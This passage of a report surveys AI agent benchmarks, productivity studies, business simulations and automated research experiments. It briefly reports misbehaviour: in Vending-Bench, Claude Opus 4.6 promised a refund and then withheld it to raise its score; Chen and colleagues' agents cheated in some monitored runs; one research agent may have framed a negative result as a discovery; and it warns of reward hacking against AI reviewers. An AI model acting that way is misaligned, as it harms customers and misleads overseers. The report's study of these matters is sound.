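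In *GDPval*, too, work that lost to a professional's was often still usable. Patwardhan and colleagues had other experts rate a sample of GPT-5's losing deliverables. The experts rated about half as acceptable but worse than the professional's, and preferred the model's version in 23 per cent of cases. They rated 29 per cent as bad or catastrophic, including about 3 per cent that were catastrophic. GPT-5 lost about 61 per cent of its comparisons, so if the sample was typical, a little under one in five of all its deliverables was unfit for use.

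The graders make mistakes too, and under all-or-nothing marking a single wrong mark can fail a whole task. Koc and colleagues had people check 278 decisions by ShellBench's judge, GPT-6.1 Sol. People agreed with 186 of its 198 passes but only 64 of its 80 fails. When the judge marked 40 unchanged submissions repeatedly, six received both a pass and a fail. GPT-6.1 Sol was also one of the models tested. It came third with 61.4 per cent, 1.1 points behind Astra, so differences this small are a poor basis for choosing a model.

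### Doing it again

Someone who delegates a recurring job needs the agent to succeed every time. GPT-6 Astra passed 62.5 per cent of its ShellBench attempts, averaged over five harnesses and three levels of reasoning effort. With three attempts at a task, it succeeded at least once in 75.1 per cent of cases and all three times in 48.8 per cent.

Astra always succeeded on about half of the tasks, always failed on a quarter, and had mixed results on the remaining quarter, the only tasks where trying again can help. These results are more consistent than they would be if every task were equally hard for Astra and each attempt independent. It would then have succeeded three times in a row only 24 per cent of the time ($0.625^3$).

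Another test, graded by a program, found a similar spread between attempts, so inconsistent judging can't fully explain it. Help Net Security's *macOS is becoming a proving ground for AI agents* (2026) describes MacAgentBench, which has 676 tasks in ordinary Mac applications. The best system, given four attempts at each task, solved 85.2 per cent of the tasks at least once and 58.6 per cent every time.

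Much of that system's success came from instructions that people had written in advance. Its harness, OpenClaw, includes them for common jobs such as managing reminders. On tasks these instructions covered, Claude Opus 4.6 with OpenClaw solved 89.4 per cent, compared with 55.9 per cent for a plain agent that used only the screen, mouse and keyboard. On tasks they didn't cover, the advantage disappeared, and most models did worse with OpenClaw than without it. The instructions turn a vague request into a familiar procedure, so an employer whose office handles invoices in an unusual way should expect something closer to the lower results.

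ShellBench, by contrast, found little difference between harnesses. The five harnesses averaged between 42.9 and 45.2 per cent across the eleven models that ran in all of them, while the models ranged from 18.8 to 62.5 per cent. Harnesses mattered more among the five best models, where they accounted for 16.5 per cent of the variation in scores.

Even the ranking of models depends on the test. Artificial Analysis' current leaderboard, *AA-Briefcase v1.1*, ranks Claude Sonnet 5.5 first, ahead of Claude Fable 5.2, but on ShellBench Sonnet 5.5 passed 37.9 per cent of attempts and Fable 5.2 passed 61.9. Reasoning effort explains part of the reversal. Sonnet's top leaderboard entry uses the maximum effort setting, whereas ShellBench averages three settings, across which Sonnet's score rose from 29.8 to 48.9 per cent. AA-Briefcase also gives credit for analysis and presentation, and combines everything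 into a rating that only ranks models against each other. Sonnet's first place therefore doesn't show that it completes many more tasks than the 3 per cent Fable 5 completed in June.

Changes to a test can also look like progress by agents. On Snorkel AI's leaderboard for *Agents' Last Exam*, GPT-6 Astra passed 34.2 per cent of tasks in the earlier version and 42.6 per cent in version 1.1. The model and the harness were the same, so the changes to the test probably account for most of the increase.

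### From missing files to missed requirements

Stronger models fail for different reasons than weaker ones. Artificial Analysis grouped the failures on AA-Briefcase by how well each model did overall. Weaker models most often overlooked relevant files or produced something unusable, or nothing at all. Stronger models usually delivered plausible work that missed some requirements, including ones scattered across several sources. Wrong or unfinished analysis and formatting errors were common at every level.

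These are shares of each group's failures, so missed requirements can make up a larger share for strong models just because those models make fewer other mistakes. But missed requirements are also harder for an employer to notice. A missing report is obvious, but a reader can only tell that a polished report ignores a budget limit from an old email if they know about the email.

Artificial Analysis also worked out how many files a model needs to read to pass each check. The strongest group of models passed about 55 per cent of the checks that depended only on the prompt and about 40 per cent of those that needed five or more files. If using each of five files were a separate step, a 94 per cent chance of success at each step would be enough to explain that drop ($0.55 \times 0.94^5 = 0.40$). These models failed nearly half of the checks even when the prompt contained everything they needed,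 so searching through files is only part of the problem.

Sun and colleagues studied the failures of Claude Opus 4.7 in Claude Code on *Agents' Last Exam* and traced about three quarters to misunderstanding the task or choosing the wrong approach. They see a lack of specialist knowledge as the main cause, and found that agents often wrote improvised scripts instead of using the software an expert would choose. This suggests that even an exact specification still calls for judgement, since a reader may need specialist knowledge to understand what it requires.

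Some requirements missing from a brief are easy to add with a general prompt. GPT-5 often lost comparisons in GDPval because of its formatting, so Patwardhan and colleagues gave it a general checklist that included converting its documents to images and checking them before submitting. GPT-5 then inspected its work in 97 per cent of runs, up from 15 per cent. The share of slide files with serious formatting errors fell from 86 to 64 per cent, and prompting raised its win rate by five percentage points. Later models seem to need less prompting. On AA-Briefcase, Claude Fable 5 looked at images of its work about 21 times per task.

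### Does the help save time?

An agent that succeeds less than half the time can still be worth using if checking its work is much quicker than doing the job. Patwardhan and colleagues estimated the expected time when a professional tries the model once and does the task alone if the result isn't good enough:

$$T = M + R + (1 - w)H$$

Here $M$ is the model's working time, $R$ the time to review the result, $w$ the chance that the result is good enough, and $H$ the time the professional needs to do the task alone. For GPT-5, $M$ averaged about 4.5 minutes, $R$ 109 minutes and $H$ 404 minutes, and $w$ was 0.39. The expected time is then $4.5 + 109 + 0.61 \times 404 = 360$ minutes, which is 11 per cent less than working alone. Below a success rate of about 28 per cent, the professional would lose time by using the model.

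Reviewing the output cancels most of the gain, even though GDPval's requests are detailed. With a loose brief, a reviewer may also have to work out which interpretation the agent chose and whether it missed something. The formula assumes that the reviewer catches every bad result, and it leaves out the harm from serious mistakes the reviewer misses.

In early 2025, METR ran a randomised trial to measure whether AI tools save software developers time in real work. Sixteen experienced developers worked on 246 tasks in open-source projects they knew well, and METR randomly allowed or barred AI tools for each task. The developers took 19 per cent longer with AI, yet afterwards believed it had made them 20 per cent faster. The tools lacked the developers' knowledge of many unwritten project requirements, and the developers spent time checking and correcting their output.

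In February 2026, METR reported on its attempt to repeat the experiment with newer tools. Developers from the original trial now seemed to take 18 per cent less time with AI, and new recruits 4 per cent less, though both estimates were compatible with no effect. METR considered the results unreliable because many developers had withheld tasks they did not want to do without AI. If those were the tasks where AI helped most, the true saving was larger.

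In earlier field experiments at Microsoft, Accenture and a third large company, Kevin Zheyuan Cui, Mert Demirer and colleagues found that developers given access to an AI coding assistant completed about 26 per cent more tasks, measured by the code changes they submitted. This more favourable result doesn't contradict METR's trial, because the company studies covered nearly 5,000 developers, many of them less experienced, and counted changes instead of timing individual tasks.

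A count of changes also does not show whether quality has fallen. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University compared 807 open-source projects that had adopted the AI programming tool Cursor with similar projects that had not. The adopters produced much more code at first, but this gain disappeared within a few months. Automatic warnings about possible faults rose by about 30 per cent and code complexity by about 40 per cent, and both stayed higher. The study was observational, so something else may have changed in those projects when they adopted Cursor. But the results would fit a tool that did what developers requested while making the code harder to maintain.

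### Running a small shop

"Run this shop at a profit" is a looser brief than any in the five tests. In spring 2025, Anthropic and the testing company Andon Labs gave it to Claude Sonnet 3.7 in an experiment called Project Vend. The model chose the stock and prices for a small shop in Anthropic's office, dealt with suppliers by email and answered customers in a chat channel, while people handled the goods.

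The model lost money running the shop. It found suppliers for unusual requests, but it sold metal cubes for less than they had cost and let customers talk it into discounts. When someone offered $100 for a six-pack of a soft drink that sold online for $15, it only noted the request for later. These decisions needed little calculation, but the model acted like a helpful assistant rather than a shopkeeper.

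In the second phase, which it described in December 2025, Anthropic used newer models and gave them better tools for tracking customers and costs. The shop mostly stopped having loss-making weeks. Anthropic attributed much of the improvement to fixed procedures, such as having the model check prices and delivery times before making an offer. A second model acting as chief executive helped much less, because it approved most requests for lenient treatment. As with the recipes in MacAgentBench, people had made the job more definite, so the better results don't show how much the models' own judgement had improved.

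Vending-Bench, Andon Labs' simulation of a vending-machine business, makes it easier to compare models. In its second version, an agent starts with $500 and runs the business for a simulated year, and its score is its final bank balance. Gemini 3 Pro finished with about $5,500 on average in November 2025, and Claude Opus 4.6 with about $8,000 in February 2026. Both made a profit, but Andon Labs estimated that a good strategy could earn about $63,000.

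The bank balance is an exact score for this job, but it doesn't measure whether the agent treats people as a shopkeeper should. Andon Labs told the agent to do whatever it took to maximise its balance. In one run, Opus 4.6 promised a customer a refund for a faulty product and then decided not to pay it, which raised its score.

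## Can systems do research when they must also choose the question or judge the result?

An agent running Vending-Bench's simulated business can check its bank balance to see how it is doing, but researchers rarely have a comparable measure of progress. They have to choose a question, design a study that could answer it, carry out the study and judge what the result means. A mistake at any of these stages can make the work in the others worthless.

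AI systems have done better at carrying out studies than at other stages of research. In Anthropic's *Claude accelerates protein design*, people chose 15 target proteins and wrote an initial prompt, and Claude ran the design campaign with very little help. More than 20 per cent of the designs were hits, although the rate varied from 0 to 90 per cent between targets. Claude didn't have to choose the targets or decide what counted as a hit.

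### Six days on somebody else's question

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, left much more to the agents. They asked an agent to answer the central question from each of two papers submitted to the machine-learning conference NeurIPS. The papers were unpublished, so the agents could not look up the answers. The researchers who wrote them, and who had spent months on the same questions, then reviewed the agent's paper as they would a conference submission.

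One question was whether researchers can separate, measure and control a language model's personality traits by changing its weights. The other was how to build an alarm that goes off when a model that makes predictions from tables of data becomes less accurate. The alarm has to work before anyone knows the right answers. For example, a hospital might want to know that its model is less accurate for a new group of patients before seeing who falls ill.

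Both agents used Claude Opus 4.8 in the OpenClaw harness. Each had six days, $3,000 for running the model, separate computing credit, and web access. They could also ask a second copy of the model and outside AI reviewing tools to review their drafts.

The agents handled the engineering. They surveyed the literature, repaired rented computers that kept crashing, and ran hundreds of experiments. People stepped in only for logistics, such as fixing a bug in OpenClaw, and later to extend the deadline and ask for clearer writing. Nine of the eleven colleagues whom Kirgis et al. had surveyed beforehand wrongly expected an agent to get stuck on errors it couldn't resolve.

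The original authors still rejected both papers, scoring the personality paper 2 out of 6 and the alarm paper 1 out of 6. They objected mainly to the studies' design and conclusions.

For the alarm, the agent tested several signals from inside the model, found that none worked well enough, and concluded that no such signal could. The reviewer, Viet Nguyen, agreed from experience that those signals don't work, but called the generalisation to every possible signal "proof by example". The agent also proposed an alarm based only on the model's predictions. It scored 0.76 on artificially altered data and 0.60 on real changes (0.5 is no better than guessing). Nguyen thought this alarm largely repeated published methods.

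In the personality study, the agent trained models on text that showed a trait, such as cheerfulness, and then measured the trait mainly by counting words from a list. The reviewer, David Africa, objected that this could be circular, because a model trained on cheerful text will use more cheerful words even if nothing else about its behaviour has changed.

### Giving up on good ideas too soon

Both reviewers found the agents' first hypotheses reasonable and similar to their own early ideas, but the agents abandoned these hypotheses after small, weak tests. In the personality study, the agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. The other agent rejected six approaches to the alarm within fourteen hours and never tried a new one, though it had more than 100 hours left. Both agents began with their most ambitious idea, so rejecting ideas too quickly left them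 with the least interesting ones.

The agents' own AI reviewer never recommended acceptance in about fifteen rounds of revision, and it raised many of the faults that the human reviewers later found. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims, but they needed to redesign the study or start again.

Kirgis and colleagues suggest that a reliable AI reviewer of research could provide a reward for reinforcement learning. Their experiment can't show whether the reviewer it used was reliable, because both papers were bad and a reviewer that rejected everything would have done equally well. *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas* (2026) cites evidence that model-written reviews give too much weight to technical validity and too little to novelty, compared with expert reviews. As with rubrics, a model trained with such reviews as its reward might learn to satisfy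 the reviewer without doing better research.

Some failures did not come from having to use judgement. Both papers exceeded the nine-page limit, an exact instruction that the agents seem to have lost track of during a long job. One agent never used the paid review that Kirgis and colleagues had given it, and both agents left more than half of their $3,000 unspent.

### How much two rejections show

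Two papers are too few to estimate how often agents would succeed. Before the experiment, the surveyed colleagues gave a median probability of 30 per cent that an agent would write an acceptable paper. If that was right and the two attempts were independent, both would fail 49 per cent of the time ($0.7^2$), so the two rejections are quite compatible with the colleagues' estimate.

The reasons for rejection are more informative than the number of rejections, because they recurred under different conditions. Kirgis and colleagues repeated the alarm study with GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, OpenAI's own harness. This agent did find real data to test its alarm on, but its experiments were again too small and it contributed nothing new. It also mismanaged its budget in the opposite way, spending the $3,000 in just over two days.

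The reviewers knew that an AI system had written the papers, and they may have preferred their own approach to the question. They were also coauthors of the evaluation, whose core team includes well-known sceptics of imminent, runaway AI self-improvement. Kirgis and colleagues disclosed all this and published the reviews. The agents had no option to report failure, which may have led one to present a negative result as a discovery. Developers have since released stronger models.

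Some AI-written papers have passed blind peer review. In 2025, one of three manuscripts by Sakana's AI Scientist scored above the acceptance threshold at a conference workshop, and the company Intology reported that a leading language-research conference had accepted a paper its system Zochi wrote with human help. Kirgis and colleagues consider this weak evidence of research ability, since a developer can submit many papers and report only the successes. Peer review is also inconsistent. When NeurIPS had two committees review the same submissions, the results implied that a second committee would have rejected about half of the accepted papers.

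### When people define success first

The same model did much better in an experiment by Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), two of whom work at Anthropic. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, agents running Claude Opus 4.8 looked for training methods that would reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour in small language models, including deception, sycophancy and revealing private information. They found methods that reduced all ten.

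Chen and colleagues had settled what success meant before the agents began. They defined sycophancy, for instance, as giving in to a user's stated belief instead of holding to the truth. For each behaviour they chose three to five benchmarks, and measured how much of the possible improvement a method achieved on each:

$$c = \frac{\text{score after training} - \text{score before}}{1 - \text{score before}}$$

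A model that goes from 0.4 to 0.7 has achieved half of the possible improvement, so $c$ is 0.5. The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of these values, which for three benchmarks is $(c_1 c_2 c_3)^{1/3}$. Values of 0.5, 0.5 and 0.5 have the same ordinary average as 0.8, 0.7 and 0, but the geometric mean is 0.5 for the first set and zero for the second. An agent therefore couldn't succeed by improving two benchmarks and ignoring the third.

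Five agents worked on each behaviour in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each proposed a method, trained the model for about half an hour, received a score, and shared the result with the others. A separate check disqualified methods that damaged the model's general abilities. An agent could see from its score within the hour that an idea had failed, and try another. The agents in Kirgis and colleagues' study instead had to decide for themselves whether an idea had failed or they had tested it badly.

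For all ten behaviours, the top-scoring method also improved results on a benchmark that the agents had never seen. The gains carried over to larger models, and mostly to simulated conversations designed to provoke bad behaviour. But the improvement didn't generalise when agents worked with only one benchmark, so the people who assembled a varied set contributed a good deal to the success. Monitoring also caught cheating in 2.4 per cent of the 1,601 runs, and the researchers excluded those runs.

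Chen and colleagues also paid 28 experienced safety researchers to propose methods for comparison with the agents', allowing up to eight hours for each. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven behaviours the proposals covered, after 6.4 hours of work on average.

This comparison favours the agents, as the researchers acknowledge. People submitted one untested idea and could not revise it, while the agents saw their scores and kept working. For three of the seven behaviours, no human idea that passed the check on general abilities scored above zero, which is not very surprising for a first draft. The agents' result was also the best of about 150 scored methods, some of which will have scored well by luck. If 150 equally good methods had random errors in their scores with a standard deviation of 0.05, the highest score would typically be about 0.13 too high.

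Giving the agents a human idea as a starting point did not improve their results. That makes sense when testing an idea takes half an hour, because a poor starting point wastes little time. The starting point would matter more in a study that takes months.

Chen and colleagues chose these behaviours partly because benchmarks for them already existed, and they distinguish such behaviours from safety problems where people can't easily tell whether a solution works. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that automated research on those hard-to-judge problems could look convincing while containing errors that neither people nor agents notice. Nguyen and Africa could spot the faults in the agents' papers because they had already worked on the answers, which most people who delegate research won't have done.

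### Ideas before and after testing

Kirgis and colleagues supplied the question, and Chen and colleagues supplied both the question and the test. Studies of idea generation come closer to testing whether a system can choose what to investigate. In an earlier blind study, Si and colleagues had a language model generate 4,000 candidate ideas per topic, removed duplicates, and ranked the rest in a tournament. Expert reviewers rated the resulting ideas as more novel than human experts' ideas.

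For *The Ideation–Execution Gap* (2025), the researchers then recruited 43 experts to carry out ideas, assigning each person a model-written or a human one at random. Reviewers scored the finished projects. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026) lists how the average ratings changed from the proposal to the finished project:

| Rating | Model-written ideas | Human ideas |
|---|---|---|
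| Novelty | −1.05 | −0.01 |
| Excitement | −1.76 | +0.08 |
| Effectiveness | −1.88 | −0.05 |
| Overall | −1.98 | −0.63 |

Before anyone had tried them, the model's ideas scored higher on expected effectiveness, 6.00 to 4.83. Afterwards they scored lower, 4.13 to 4.78. The study shows that the early lead was misleading, but it doesn't establish that the model's ideas were worse, because the final difference was not statistically significant when the researchers compared idea by idea.

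A reviewer who reads only a proposal has to guess whether the method will work, and a fluent description may lead them to overrate it. The ideas in this study came from models that are now well out of date, so newer ones may do better, but untested ideas are still hard to judge.

If many researchers take suggestions from AI systems, it also matters whether the systems all suggest the same things. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) argues that they largely do, finding that different models give strikingly similar answers to open-ended requests. In its best-known example, it reports that answers to the request "Write a metaphor involving time" fall into just two groups.

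Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) re-examined this example in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* They did not find two groups, whether they plotted the answers, grouped them statistically or had a language model label what each one compared time to. They also object that the original study compared answers to the same request with answers to unrelated requests, since any two metaphors about time will resemble each other more than either resembles a recipe for soup. Some extra similarity remained in their analysis, and they leave open whether the hivemind is real.

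They also found that changing the prompt reliably made the answers more varied, contrary to the original paper's conclusion that the fix had to come from training. Variety helps research only if it includes good ideas. In Chen and colleagues' experiment, how widely the agents explored was not clearly related to their scores.

### Who noticed the enzyme?

A dispute in September 2026 showed how hard it can be to establish who chose a question. Anthropic announced in *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) that Claude had made a discovery "with only high-level direction from our scientists". CRISPR is a bacterial defence system that scientists turned into a tool for editing genes.

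Anthropic's scientists chose the family of enzymes to search, reverse transcriptases, which copy RNA into DNA. According to Financial Express' *Claude discovers new gene-editing tool in 21 hours*, they told Claude to scan public databases for interesting enzymes in this family that nobody had characterised. About 950 agents narrowed some 3,500 candidates to 20 in 21 hours. One agent noticed a row of repeated DNA next to the gene for one of these enzymes in viruses that infect bacteria. People then did the laboratory work. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic unveils discovery of new enzyme system spotted by Claude model* reported that the enzyme system's function was still unknown and that outside scientists had not yet reviewed the results.

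No program can test whether an enzyme is "interesting". If the agents picked out the repeats by themselves, they partly chose the question, within a field that people had chosen. As evidence that they did, Anthropic's scientists Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues report in *Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays* that the session transcripts show Claude reading the DNA directly and recognising the repeats as unusual.

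Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a biologist at the University of Copenhagen, then said that the finding matched work his team had been sharing with Claude, as The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026) reported. In The Insider's Russian-language article *«Открытые» ИИ Anthropic ферменты биолог Марио Родригес Местре четыре года изучал*, he says he found the enzymes in 2022 and later uploaded drafts of his thesis and of a manuscript about them, and he worries that Anthropic used the drafts to train later models. Anthropic replied that it knew of no earlier publication describing the system, that it had not trained Claude on users' conversations, and that its biology team had no access to them.

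The public evidence doesn't settle whether Mestre's drafts influenced Claude. A transcript can show what Claude read during the search, but not everything it learned in training. The matching results don't prove a leak either. Mestre says his group had analysed the same data from a 2022 experiment, and two groups can find the same thing in the same data. If the drafts had no influence, Claude itself judged that these enzymes deserved attention. If they did influence it, Mestre supplied that judgement, and the agents mainly showed that they can search a huge database.

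### How the laboratories measure themselves

OpenAI's and Anthropic's claims about automated research also depend on who makes the decisions. In September 2026 OpenAI announced that it had built an "automated research intern". Engadget's *OpenAI says it reached its goal of creating an automated research intern* quotes the definition as a system that can do "well-defined research tasks under human direction", some of which would take an experienced person days. A system can meet this definition without choosing its own research question.

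eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* describes a division of labour in which people decide what to do and several agents each take on a limited part of it, and notes that OpenAI's measure of the work it gives to agents doesn't show how many researchers they could replace.

Anthropic said in September 2026 that Claude "leads" 26 per cent of its AI research and development, up from under 1 per cent in February. People still supervise this work, and the company acknowledges that its own models made the ratings behind the figure.

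Each laboratory assessed its own systems on its own work, using tasks that outsiders can't inspect. The laboratories know their work best, and their figures may be right, but both have a commercial interest in the answer. The two figures also can't be compared, because one laboratory set a threshold for defined tasks and the other estimated a share of all its research.

Anthropic has also tested research judgement more directly, by comparing a model's choice of the next step in a research session with a person's. According to the news site gentic.news, the best model's choice was better than the person's in 51 per cent of cases in November 2025 and 64 per cent in April 2026. The account is second-hand and omits who decided which step was better. Choosing the next step is also a smaller decision than choosing when to abandon an approach and start again, which the agents in Kirgis and colleagues'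 study got wrong.
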